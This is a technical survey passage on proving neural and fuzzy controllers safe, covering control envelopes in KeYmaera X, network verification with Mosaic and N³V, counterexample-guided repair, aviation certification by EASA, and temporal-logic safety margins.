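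In the paper's car-following example, the car ahead holds a constant speed. Let d be the gap, v the closing speed, b the braking, B the strongest possible braking and T the longest time between two control decisions. The printed formulas mix two sign conventions. With the signs of the toy cruise controller, where a positive b slows the car, the statement to prove is

(d > 0 and 2Bd ≥ v²) → [(ctrl; t := 0; {ḋ = −v, v̇ = −b, ṫ = 1 while t ≤ T})*] d > 0.

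The start condition 2Bd ≥ v² means that the gap d is at least v²/(2B), the distance needed to stop under full braking. The braces contain the plant, which follows its differential equations until the clock t reaches T or earlier.

The term "ctrl" stands for a control envelope, a set of permitted commands for each state, from which a controller may choose freely. Full braking is always permitted. Slightly condensed, any other b from −A to B, where A is the strongest acceleration, is permitted if

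2B(d − Tv + ½T²b) > (v − Tb)²,
and (v > Tb or v < 0 or v² < 2bd).

After T seconds, the gap is d − Tv + ½T²b and the closing speed is v − Tb. The first line therefore requires that full braking at the next decision still be enough to prevent a collision. The second line excludes runs in which the car hits the one ahead and then backs away before that decision.

The user supplies a loop invariant, a condition that stays true from one pass to the next. Here, the start condition can be used as the invariant. KeYmaera X then checks that the invariant holds at the start, that one pass through the controller and plant preserves it, and that it implies d > 0. As with a Lyapunov function, proving that one pass preserves the condition is enough to show that it holds after every pass.

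### From the envelope to the network

The method, called VerSAILLE, then transfers the envelope's safety to a network:

1. Prove the envelope safe for unlimited time, or take a proved one from the literature.
2. Extract from it a formula that relates the measurements to the new command and is true only if the envelope permits that command. A component of KeYmaera X called ModelPlex does this automatically. Engineers also use it to build runtime monitors.
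3. Ask a network verifier for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's command violates the extracted formula.
4. If no such state exists, carry the verdict back into the logic. The network becomes a small program that picks any output at all and discards the run unless the output is the network's own. Within the invariant, the envelope permits everything this program can do, so the envelope's safety proof covers the network too.

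Step 3 is an open-loop check that involves no differential equations, but step 4 establishes a closed-loop property with no time limit.

The toy cruise-control network, which failed the barrier condition, also fails this check. With B = 6 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, one counterexample is a gap of 1.4 metres and a closing speed of 4 m/s. Full braking would still prevent a collision, but after 0.1 s of the network's weaker braking, the gap is 1.02 metres and full braking needs 1.06 metres.

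A counterexample does not always imply a crash, because the loop may never reach the state it describes, or the envelope may exclude commands that are safe.

### Closing the gap to linear verifiers

Even this simple car produces polynomials, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The extracted formula also has an irregular logical structure. Every choice in the envelope adds an "or", every test adds an "and", and the two can be nested. The aircraft formulas that Teuber and colleagues check contain up to 112 different inequalities, nested up to nine levels deep. By contrast, network verifiers usually take a list of linear limits on the inputs and an "or" of linear conditions on the outputs.

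Mosaic, the algorithm they developed for this problem, turns one kind of query into the other:

1. It approximates each polynomial inequality from both sides with linear ones and adds these to the formula without deleting the original. For B = 100 and closing speeds from 0 to 100, for example, d ≥ v²/200 certainly holds if the gap is at least 50, or if the speed is at most 50 and the gap at least 12.5.
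2. It divides the inputs into regions, each with its own list of linear conditions, and collects all the unsafe outputs for a region in one query.
3. It passes each query to a linear network verifier, which returns every piece of the region where the network seems to violate the formula. On each piece the network is linear.
4. It substitutes that linear expression for the network in the original polynomials, and an SMT solver decides whether the violation is real.

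Without Step 2, Mosaic would treat each combination of conditions separately, and the verifier would repeatedly compute the network's outputs for the same inputs. One aircraft formula allows 39 trillion combinations based on logical structure alone, which Mosaic reduces to about 19,000 queries.

Step 4 makes the method complete for piecewise linear networks. The SMT solver's problem has one unknown per network input, regardless of the number of ReLUs, so the car's problem has two. Arnett and colleagues gave Z3 polynomial problems with the same number of unknowns for their pendulum.

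Alpha-beta-CROWN could take the same polynomials as part of a computation graph, but it might keep halving input ranges without finishing. The envelope permits only full braking at the edge of the invariant, so even a correct network has no margin there.

### Cars and aircraft

Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic in a tool called N³V and used reinforcement learning to train two car-following networks, with 128 and 256 ReLUs. The analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation. About 3% of the larger network's inputs led to unsafe commands, and a simulated run starting from one of these inputs ended in a crash. N³V proved a retrained version safe except at gaps below 0.08 with low relative speeds. The guarantee for unlimited time therefore depends on a backup controller that brakes in those states.

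They ran other tools on the larger network for comparison:

| Tool | States covered | Period | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N³V | all | unlimited | proved after retraining | 124 s |
| NNV | 0.009% | 0.1 s | proved | 711 s |
| CORA, JuliaReach, POLAR | 0.009% | 0.1 s | no verdict | – |
| Z3 | all | unlimited | "unknown" | 30 min |
| cvc5, MathSAT, dReal | all | unlimited | none | stopped after 12 h |

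The comparison with NNV, CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR is uneven because these tools had to compute the plant's behaviour, whereas N³V started from an envelope that had already been proved. The tools also came from the 2022 competition, and CORA and JuliaReach have since succeeded on a different cruise controller.

The car model is also unrealistic. Its maximum braking is set to 100. The paper gives no units, but in metres and seconds that would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity. More importantly, the proof covers a trip of any length only if the car ahead never brakes or speeds up.

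The aircraft study uses a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend, with a separate network for each previous advisory. Each network has 270 ReLUs, slightly fewer than an ACAS Xu network. The envelope comes from earlier work by Jeannin and others on ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. The other aircraft flies level, up to 8,000 feet above or below the pilot's aircraft, and the two are 6 to 40 seconds from a possible near-collision.

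| Previous advisory | Verdict | Counterexample regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | – | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | safe | – | 0.28 h |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
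| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

The long times are for finding every region, but the first counterexample appeared after 2 to 83 minutes. For each of the six unsafe networks, Teuber and colleagues also show a concrete encounter that ends in a near-collision. In one, the system tells the pilot to climb, then reverses to a strong descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

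For "do not climb", linear approximation alone produced only false counterexamples, so the proof needed the SMT solver in Mosaic's last step. Neither "safe" verdict covers the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search found counterexamples for the same two networks when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. The system also switches networks whenever its advisory changes, so a run that begins with a proved network can continue with an unsafe one.

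The logical model requires only a minimum acceleration from the pilot, a quarter or a third of gravity depending on the advisory, so its proofs also cover every stronger response, unlike those for the similar VerticalCAS benchmark.

A third study concerned a trained network that steers an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. The airship did not crash in 30,000 simulated steps, but N³V found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space and confirmed 72 regions with real counterexamples. Testing had missed the dangerous sequences of gusts because they were so rare in the simulated wind.

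### Other ways to divide the proof

Rossi, Bernardeschi and Cococcioni combine interval arithmetic with PVS, a general-purpose theorem prover. Interval arithmetic can supply facts about a network, such as its weakest braking over a box of gaps and speeds, and a prover then uses these facts as assumptions. Such a proof needs many small boxes near the edge of an envelope, where the required braking changes from state to state.

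Vehicle, a specification language for networks, connects network verifiers to the proof assistant Agda. According to Teuber and colleagues, Vehicle could import only linear properties in a standard form. The car-following condition contains squared terms, so it would first have to be replaced by a stricter linear condition, which a safe network might fail.

VerSAILLE requires the network to be expressed as a program in the plant's logic. In *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues (2025) remove the need for such translations by combining whole program logics, much as an SMT solver combines theories. Their case study combines a Java controller with a car approaching a stop sign. One logic handles the Java code, including integer overflow, and differential dynamic logic handles the motion. They checked in the proof assistant Isabelle that the combined proof rules are sound.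 The case study contains no neural network, but the framework could include one given a suitable logic for it.

Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, instead certify the envelope, a set of states and commands for which the plant stays in the safe region until the next measurement and a permitted command is again available when that measurement arrives. A fast numerical tool computes this set. Such tools use rounded arithmetic and nobody has verified their code, so Hellwig and colleagues derive rules for certifying the result in KeYmaera X.

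The main step is to show that one zonotope lies inside another. A general decision procedure is too slow for this, so the numerical tool finds a witness and the prover checks it using only multiplication and addition. For example, in one dimension, let the inner set be 0.1 + 0.5λ and the outer set be μ, where λ and μ range from −1 to 1. The witness is μ = 0.1 + 0.5λ. Its coefficients add up to 0.6, which is at most 1, so every point of the inner set is also in the outer one.

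Hellwig and colleagues tried this on a moving mass and a jet engine, each with two state variables, but the examples illustrate the method more than they certify an envelope. In both, they checked the containment by eye in a plot instead of proving it with the rule they had derived. The moving-mass model also includes disturbances of up to 0.1 in the velocity and the acceleration, but the stated error bounds are about a millionth of the elapsed time, far too small to contain them.

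### The cost of an envelope, and proofs without content

VerSAILLE needs an envelope before it can start. For car following, the envelope comes from basic physics, but finding one for aircraft took a separate research project. Proofs in KeYmaera X can also require a lot of manual work for complicated systems. But engineers need to prove an envelope only once and can reuse it every time they retrain the network. Teuber and colleagues see a different bottleneck, which is that few existing neural controllers are safe for unlimited time, so few can be proved safe.

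A more serious risk is that the prover certifies a faulty controller as safe because the model makes its failure impossible. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) shows two ways this can happen. Both depend on tests, which discard every run that violates an assumption.

The example is a car that must stop before an obstacle. No controller can do this if an obstacle appears right in front of a moving car, so the model discards runs in which the obstacle is closer than the braking distance, and it repeats this test in every pass of the loop. The faulty controller accelerates whenever the car will not reach the obstacle before the next decision, and ignores the distance the car will then need to stop.

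Suppose the car is at rest 1 metre from the obstacle, decides once a second and can brake at 3 m/s². It accelerates at 1.8 m/s² and after one second is 0.1 metres from the obstacle, moving at 1.8 m/s. It now needs 0.54 metres to stop. A real obstacle would stay where it is and the car would hit it. The model discards that run because it fails the test, leaving only runs in which the obstacle has moved away. KeYmaera X proved this controller safe with the invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle".

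The remedy is to require the invariant to guarantee the assumption about the environment, so that a stationary obstacle always passes the test. With the stronger invariant "the gap is at least the braking distance", the faulty controller can no longer be proved safe. The proof succeeds for a corrected controller that also reserves the distance for braking after the next decision.

The other faulty model assumes that the car never travels further between decisions than its braking distance. This assumption is about a different component, but it rules out collisions whatever the safety controller does. Selvaraj and colleagues suggest deleting the controller from the model and trying the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the original proved nothing about the controller. In an extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so no run of the model satisfies them and every safety claim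 is vacuously true.

Such a flaw in an envelope would carry over to every network that meets the extracted condition. VerSAILLE's range limits need similar care. Teuber and colleagues add a test to the plant to restrict the proof to the values on which a network was trained. If the gap grows beyond the trained range, the run disappears from the model, and the proof does not cover what the network does next.

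### A fuzzy controller in the network's place

The theorem behind VerSAILLE holds for any controller, neural or not, described by a formula that gives at least one command for every input. A fuzzy rule base written as a formula can meet this condition, so the envelope for a neural cruise controller would also work for a fuzzy one. The formula may permit several commands, as the heater model does by leaving defuzzification unspecified, and the proof then covers all of them. Teuber and colleagues do not discuss fuzzy control, and their tool accepts only ReLU networks.

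A controller can easily violate the condition that every input has a command. In the toy fuzzy controller, neither rule applies when the gap is at most 10 metres and the closing speed is at most 2 m/s, so the weighted average becomes 0/0. Without the condition, the logic would discard these runs and count the controller as safe in the states where it gives no command. The heater model can have the same defect when two power words tie.

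If the controller does not brake when no rule applies, the envelope check finds a counterexample at a gap of 0.4 metres and a closing speed of 2 m/s. It also finds violations where the rules do apply. For example, at a gap of 30.2 metres and a closing speed of 19 m/s, full braking would stop the approach with about 12 centimetres to spare, but the rules command braking of only 3.5 m/s².

For a cruise controller built like Arnett and colleagues' pendulum controller, the check would need no network verifier. In each of the 36 cells, the command is a polynomial in d and v. Substituting it into the envelope's condition gives inequalities of degree at most four in two unknowns, which an SMT solver can try to check directly. More inputs would require many more cells, and the running time of exact methods for polynomials grows doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns. Mosaic's last step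 has the same growth, but a ReLU network's pieces are linear, so substituting them does not raise the degree of the polynomials.

The theorem also covers Gaussian membership functions because it allows exponentials. With these functions, however, the check is not guaranteed to return an answer, because Teuber and colleagues show that the problem is decidable only for piecewise polynomial controllers.

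## Requirements, counterexamples and repair

An envelope gives engineers a requirement for any controller, but someone must first prove an envelope for the plant. A fuzzy rule base also helps engineers state requirements, because its rules describe in words what the controller should do. For example, engineers can require that braking exceed 3 m/s² whenever the gap is short and closing fast. Some rule bases also have named intermediate values. The engine-wear model in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* computes a damage value for each engine part, so an engineer can require that the predicted life be zero whenever a part's damage reaches its maximum.

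A ReLU network has no named values between its inputs and outputs, so its requirements must relate measurements to commands and must come from outside the network.

### Where requirements for a network come from

Physical limits are the simplest source of requirements. The toy network violates one at a gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 20 m/s, where it commands 15.9 m/s² of braking but the brakes can deliver only 6 m/s². These requirements need no model of the plant, but they exclude only absurd commands. An envelope is much stricter because it accounts for what happens after the command.

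A third source of requirements is an older controller that engineers already trust. The network's command must then stay within some tolerance of the older controller's for every input. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a case that would suit this approach. The avionics company Collins Aerospace developed a compact neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation.

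Agreement at a few points is weak evidence that two controllers behave alike. The toy network and the toy fuzzy controller both brake at 4.3 m/s² at a gap of 22 metres and a closing speed of 8 m/s, but at 30 metres and 4 m/s, the fuzzy controller brakes at 2.4 m/s² and the network at 0.1. Using the fuzzy controller as the reference also means judging the network against the fuzzy controller's mistakes. At 30.2 metres and 19 m/s, the fuzzy controller brakes at only 3.5 m/s², which is too little, while the network brakes fully, so the comparison would wrongly fault the network.

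When engineers have none of these sources, they often fall back on local robustness. They take a recorded input and require that small changes to it change the output only slightly, which means that a classifier's label must stay the same or a controller's command must stay within a tolerance. In the toy network, the recorded input could be a gap of 22 metres and a speed of 8 m/s. If the gap varies by up to 1 metre and the speed by up to 0.5 m/s, the first unit's sum varies by at most 0.35 and the braking by at most 0.53 m/s², so the network meets a tolerance of 0.6.

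### What local robustness leaves unsaid

Local robustness doesn't require the command to be right. A network that never brakes is perfectly robust at every sample.

Proving robustness around individual samples also covers very little of the input space. Suppose a verifier proves robustness around 10,000 samples of a network with five inputs, and each input may vary by 1% of its range in either direction. The box around each sample fills at most 0.02⁵ of the space, so all 10,000 together fill at most about 0.003%.

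The larger gap is that a robust controller can perform worse in closed loop than a sensitive one. For example, a plant with next state x′ = 2x + u runs away unless the controller acts. A robustness requirement might allow the command u to change by at most 0.1 when x changes by 0.1. The controller u = −0.5x meets this requirement, but the closed loop becomes x′ = 1.5x and diverges. The controller u = −1.9x violates it, because its command changes by 0.19, yet its closed loop is x′ = 0.1x, which converges quickly. Robustness is still useful against sensor noise, but proving it does not establish safety or stability unless the proof also includes the plant.

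### Reading a counterexample

The fuzzy controller's failure at 30.2 metres and 19 m/s shows how a violation can be traced to a rule. At that point, "the gap is short and it is closing fast" holds to degree 0.495, and "the gap is long" holds to degree 0.505. The rule for long gaps is at fault because it commands gentle braking at any speed. An engineer could restrict it to "IF the gap is long AND it is not closing fast THEN brake gently". The rule's strength at the counterexample would then fall to 0, and the controller would brake fully.

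But this edit leaves the controller with no command at 60 metres and 15 m/s, because no rule now applies. It used to brake gently there, which was fine, since full braking needs less than 19 metres. A third rule for gaps that are long and closing fast would cover this case, but it must command at least 5.3 m/s² or the original violation returns. The car would then brake hard for a vehicle 200 metres away. Two words are too few to describe the gap, so the engineer needs a third, such as "medium".

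A readable rule base lets an engineer find the cause of a violation, although this gets harder with more inputs. In a grid with five inputs, up to 32 rules can contribute to a violation. Every edit still needs a new check of all the requirements, including coverage. The StarCraft tank that did not fire after its repair is a larger example of the same problem.

For a network, a counterexample is a point, or a region if the verifier computes one. In the toy network, the state with a gap of 1.4 metres and a closing speed of 4 m/s violates the envelope, because the network brakes at 4.4 m/s² and the envelope requires at least 4.9. Raising the output weight of the first unit from 1.5 to 1.7 fixes this state. But the unit's sum is almost the same here (2.86) as at 22 metres and 8 m/s (2.80), where the car has ample room, so braking in that state also rises, from 4.3 to 4.9 m/s². A gap of 1.34 metres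 at 4 m/s requires 5.9 m/s², which takes a weight of about 2.03, and the car then brakes at 5.8 m/s² when the gap is 22 metres. No choice of output weights makes the network brake hard enough in the emergency without also braking hard in the harmless case.

In a closed loop, the counterexample is a whole run of the system. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. At full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds. If the driver releases the throttle partway, the car peaks at 119.6 within the period and passes 120 only afterwards. The paper's tool reports the moment when a run comes closest to breaking the requirement, or breaks it by the most.

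The tool uses a language model to propose the next input to simulate, and gives the model the signal names, such as "throttle" and "speed". On 14 of 21 benchmark requirements it needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools, and on six it typically found a violation in the first simulation. The signal names belong to the system's inputs and outputs, so they are also available when the controller is a neural network.

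### Retraining and patching a network

The usual repair is to retrain on the counterexamples, as is done with Lyapunov functions. Retraining changes weights that affect the outputs for many inputs, so it can introduce new failures, and Kresse and colleagues note that the cycle of training and checking is not guaranteed to end. Set-based training includes the computed sets of outputs or states in the training loss. This makes a later proof more likely to succeed, as with the navigation network that CORA verified in 2 seconds instead of 412, but the trained network must still be verified.

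Other methods edit chosen weights so that the outputs meet explicit constraints, or keep the original network unchanged and add a patch. REASSURE, for example, patches the network with a small extra network that acts only in the region that needs correction. These methods can guarantee that the constraints hold after the repair. But they consider the network separately from the system it controls, so someone has to know which command would have been right in each state. If a car is already too close to an obstacle to stop, constraining its present command won't help, and the repair has to change an earlier command.

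### Repair guided by a failed proof

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, uses reachability analysis to find that earlier command. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of box-shaped cells and give one fixed command in each, as the group's differentiable weightless controllers do. Because the command is constant within a cell, the analysis needs to approximate only the plant, not the controller.

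The procedure alternates between searching forwards and backwards:

1. Follow the set of possible states forwards, one control step at a time, as a collection of boxes that each lie in a single cell.
2. If a box can lead to an unsafe state, look for another command that avoids it.
3. If no command works, the intervention comes too late. Go back one step and look for a command from which the controller can stay safe for one step more. Every box that might follow must have a safe command of its own.
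4. Collect the corrections. Two of them may demand different commands in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one assignment that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original controller. If there is none, go back further.
5. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The repair is complete when the analysis reaches the horizon without a violation. If the set of reachable states stops growing before that, the proof holds for unlimited time. ReachECO records states from which no available command can prevent a violation, so that it does not search them again. Kresse and colleagues call these states the losing set.

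Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always ends and that any controller it returns is safe. It finds a repair if one exists among the commands it tries, the over-approximation of the plant is tight enough to confirm the repair, and the constraint solver doesn't run out of time. Otherwise it returns "unknown".

They first tested ReachECO on a cruise controller that follows a car moving at constant speed. Among states with a gap below 100 and the cars closing, the starting states covered about 96% of those from which a collision is still avoidable. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved each safe for unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after repair.

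The comparison covers three other approaches. The first retrains the controller on failures that a verifier finds and on safe examples from the original controller, and repeats until the proof succeeds. The verifier is BBReach for the cell-based controllers and N³V for ReLU networks. The second combines N³V with a REASSURE patch. The third, STLGym, trains the controller for another 200,000 steps with a reward that reflects the safety requirement.

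| Method | Given in advance | Proved safe | Commands changed | Average change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | losing set | yes | 8% | 0.036 | 2 s |
| BBReach, retraining | losing set | yes | 97% | 0.324 | 25 s |
| N³V, retraining | losing set | yes | 48% | 0.036 | 29 min |
| N³V, REASSURE patch | losing set | no verdict | 1% | 0.003 | 88 s |
| ReachECO | unsafe states | yes | 13% | 0.057 | 19 s |
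| STLGym | unsafe states | no | 41% | 0.151 | 47 s |

These figures come closest to showing how often a repair disturbs behaviour that was already correct, but they count all changed commands, and a changed command can be better than the old one. N³V with retraining altered nearly half of all commands, but by so little that its average change equals ReachECO's. The damage is clearer with STLGym, where the reward dropped substantially in some runs, and no controller was safe in every simulation afterwards.

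The REASSURE patch changed the least, partly because its network was already safer. But N³V doesn't support the patched network's architecture, so the repair is unproven. ReachECO's task was also easier in the run where it was given only the unsafe states, because full braking was the only alternative command it tried. With 11 possible commands, the search became infeasible for gaps up to 100. For gaps up to 30, it took 163 seconds without recording a losing set and 29 seconds when it recorded one.

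The second benchmark is the docking spacecraft, which no tool in the 2025 competition could verify for the full starting region. Kresse and colleagues used a larger starting region and required safety until the spacecraft had docked, which took more than 850 steps. They proved this for three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no repair. Another had shown no failures in simulation but needed changes in 5 cells. The third was safe in only 76% of simulated runs and needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Since one controller was proved safe without repair, much of the success is due to the type of controller. The competition's own network, which uses tanh, has still not been proved safe.

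The third benchmark, a car that steers around two obstacles, shows how a repair can alter a controller that may not be faulty. The car never hit anything in 1,000 simulated runs with the original controller, but the analysis found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Simulated runs almost never entered some of those cells. Either the simulations missed a rare failure, or the over-approximation produced a false one and the repair changed correct commands.

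All three systems have few state variables, and the exact patches depend on a controller whose input space is divided into cells. An ordinary ReLU network has no equivalent of a table entry, but a rule in a fuzzy controller comes close. In a grid with two inputs, changing one rule's output affects at most the four cells around that rule's peak. ReachECO's idea might therefore carry over to fuzzy controllers, but the analysis would have to bound the commands, which vary within each cell.

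### Turning a network into rules

Distillation is an attempt to give a trained network readable parts. A program evaluates the network at many states and fits a decision tree or a set of fuzzy rules to the outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention such rule extraction as one way to explain a network's outputs to engineers and users.

The toy network can be distilled by hand for gaps from 10 to 50 metres and closing speeds from 0 to 10 m/s. Use triangular membership functions that peak at the values below and the product t-norm, and give each of the six rules the network's own command at its peak:

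| Closing speed | Gap 10 m | Gap 30 m | Gap 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| 10 m/s | 7.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

The rules match the network at the six peaks and never brake less than it does. The largest error is 1.25 m/s², at 35 metres and 5 m/s on the network's fold, where the rules brake at 1.35 m/s² and the network at 0.1 m/s².

One requirement is braking of at least 3 m/s² for gaps from 10 to 22 metres and closing speeds from 8 to 10 m/s. The rules brake at 4.5 m/s² or more in that range. Subtracting the error shows that the network brakes at 3.3 m/s² or more, so it also meets the requirement. If the requirement were 4 m/s², the rules would still meet it, but this argument would not prove that the network does, even though the network never brakes below 4.3 m/s² in that range.

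The error bound also has to be proved by running a network verifier on the difference between the network and the distilled rules. Comparing the two at sampled states is not enough. Verifying the network directly is easier for a single requirement, but distillation is worthwhile if the same error bound can be used for many requirements.

In a closed loop, the network's error recurs at every step, so the proof for the rules must still hold when that error is added as a disturbance. For example, the loop x′ = x + u, where x′ is the next state, converges to 0 when u = −0.5x. If the network's command can differ from −0.5x by up to ε, the proof shows only that the state ends up within about 2ε of 0.

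The alternative is to discard the network and run the simpler controller. The proof then needs no error bound, but performance may be worse. Kresse and colleagues trained their cell-based controllers directly instead of distilling them, and their results on the docking task give a rough idea of the loss in performance. The competition's tanh network had an average reward of 3.10, compared with 3.07, 2.99 and 3.00 for the three cell-based controllers. The last of these rose to 3.06 after its repair.

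### Whether readable rules make verification easy

A rule can be easy to read but hard to judge. One of the 411 rules in the engine-wear model assigns a compressor efficiency modifier of −0.00186 when one sensor reads high, another low and a third medium. No engineer could confirm that number by reading the rule.

Automatic tuning can also change what the words in the rules mean. In the engine-wear model, the designers trained the rules for each part's health against known health values, then froze them and trained only the upper levels to predict remaining life. For comparison, they let this training change the damage values too. The average error on engines with several faults fell from 8.1 to 6.8 flights, but the value labelled "compressor damage" no longer measured damage to the compressor. A proof about that value would still be valid, but a mechanic could not use it to judge the compressor's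 condition.

Even frozen rules depend on what the sensors can measure. The designers tried all 286 combinations of three sensors for each of ten health values. Three values passed their tests clearly, three barely passed, and the four for the fan and the low-pressure compressor failed. When the designers left engines with only fan damage out of the training data, the model's error on those engines was 19.6 flights, compared with 10 to 13 for the other kinds of fault. The fan's damage value rose only partway as the engines wore out. The property "if a part's damage is complete, the predicted life is zero" could therefore be proved, and the model could still miss a real fan failure.

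Readable rules help an engineer state requirements and trace faults, as long as the words in them keep their ordinary meanings. They do little to speed up solving, which depends on the arithmetic and the number of cases. The restaurant-tip controller that caused timeouts in QAlloy-F is easy to read, while solvers now check the ACAS Xu networks, which are not, in seconds.

### What aviation authorities ask for

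Established aviation software standards assume that engineers can trace each line of code to a requirement, which is impossible for a network's weights. Test coverage also fails to show how thoroughly a network has been tested. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, point out that one test case can exercise every neuron and so reach 100% coverage.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would reportedly at first accept only components trained offline by supervised learning. It would also exclude its two highest assurance levels, which cover failures that could be catastrophic or hazardous. Most controllers in this field are trained by reinforcement learning, and many would steer a vehicle directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration is starting with individual projects of low criticality. It agreed with Collins on how to show that a network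 complies with the rules when it advises on cruising altitude and the pilot can ignore its advice.

On 10 November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people and includes both supervised and unsupervised learning. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the separate areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released further draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning, automation without a person present, and symbolic AI, which might include hand-written fuzzy rules.

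None of this establishes how much formal proof counts as evidence of compliance. In a September summary for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs its function safely within a declared range of conditions. The summary lists requirements, verification, robustness testing, control of the training data and monitoring in service, but does not mention formal proof. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal analysis of neural networks as one of several means of compliance that EASA is exploring.

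The most direct support comes from EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study with Collins, which concluded that formal methods can help meet some of EASA's objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground, so it involved no plant and no closed loop. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have not yet said which tools and methods satisfy the objectives. A manufacturer with a proof about a neural controller would therefore have to persuade the authority that the proof is acceptable evidence for a particular objective.

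## Degrees of truth, safety margins and probabilities

A verifier returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown", but engineers who must persuade an authority often want a number as well. Fuzzy and neural research both provide numbers, but these mean different things. Suppose a car must stay more than 5 metres behind another, and three successive measurements of the distance in one run are 9, 7 and 5.5 metres.

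- The safety margin is 0.5 metres, the smallest amount by which the distance exceeded the limit.
- Let the degree to which a distance is "far" rise in a straight line from 0 at 5 metres to 1 at 15. The three degrees are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, so the car was far to degree 0.05 at worst.
- The probability that the car will comply on its next run is unknown, because a single run cannot reveal it.

The degree of 0.05 measures how well the word "far" fits the car's distance of 5.5 metres. It is not a 5% chance, because the distance was certain.

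### Margins in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, combines comparisons such as "the distance is above 5 metres" with words for time such as "always" and "eventually". *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) traces STL's numerical version to Donzé and Maler (2010). Specialists call the number this version produces "robustness", but "margin" avoids confusion with the local robustness of a neural network.

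Write ρ(φ, t) for the margin of a requirement φ at time t, and d(t) for the distance. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives these rules, here with the distance as the example:

ρ(d > 5, t) = d(t) − 5
ρ(not φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
ρ(φ and ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
ρ(always φ, t) = the lowest ρ(φ, t′) over the times t′ in the required period
ρ(eventually φ, t) = the highest ρ(φ, t′) over the same times

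In the example run, "always above 5 metres" has the margin min(4, 2, 0.5) = 0.5, and "eventually above 8 metres" has the margin max(1, −1, −2.5) = 1. The two requirements together have the margin min(0.5, 1) = 0.5. The run meets a requirement if the margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. A margin of exactly 0 doesn't determine whether the run meets the requirement.

The size of the margin matters too. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines the ideal margin as how far one can disturb a run before the verdict changes. The margin given by the rules above is never larger than this, but it can be smaller. For example, "above 5 metres or below 6 metres" is true at every distance, yet at 5.5 metres the rules give a margin of only 0.5 metres.

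The result also depends on how the engineer writes the requirement. "The square of the distance is above 25" is equivalent to the original limit of 5 metres, but its margin at 5.5 metres is 5.25 instead of 0.5. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) avoids this by measuring how far the current state is from the nearest state where the comparison's truth value changes, which is 0.5 metres for both versions of the requirement.

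Units cause a similar problem. Suppose the closing speed must also stay below 2.5 m/s and peaks at 2.1 m/s. The combined margin is then min(0.5, 0.4) = 0.4, but with the speed in km/h it is min(0.5, 1.44) = 0.5. The verdict is the same, but the combined margin has no clear meaning unless the quantities share a common scale.

*Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses a margin in time instead. Suppose the gap must reach 20 metres within 10 seconds, and it does so after 7 seconds and stays there. The same run could happen up to 3 seconds later and still comply.

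Each of these margins describes a single run. A margin that covers every run requires the set of reachable states or an over-approximation of it. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) proves such margins in differential dynamic logic, the logic of KeYmaera X. Its "forward safety" is the shortest distance between the reachable states and the unsafe ones.

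One example is a cooling system that must keep a temperature from exceeding 105 degrees. The temperature starts at 100, and the controller decides at least once a minute whether to cool. If the sensor reads more than 100, the controller cools and the temperature falls by half a degree per minute. Otherwise, the temperature rises by 1 degree per minute. It can therefore reach at most 101, which leaves a margin of 4 degrees. If an attacker can shift the sensor's reading by up to 2 degrees, the temperature can reach 103, which leaves a margin of 2 degrees.

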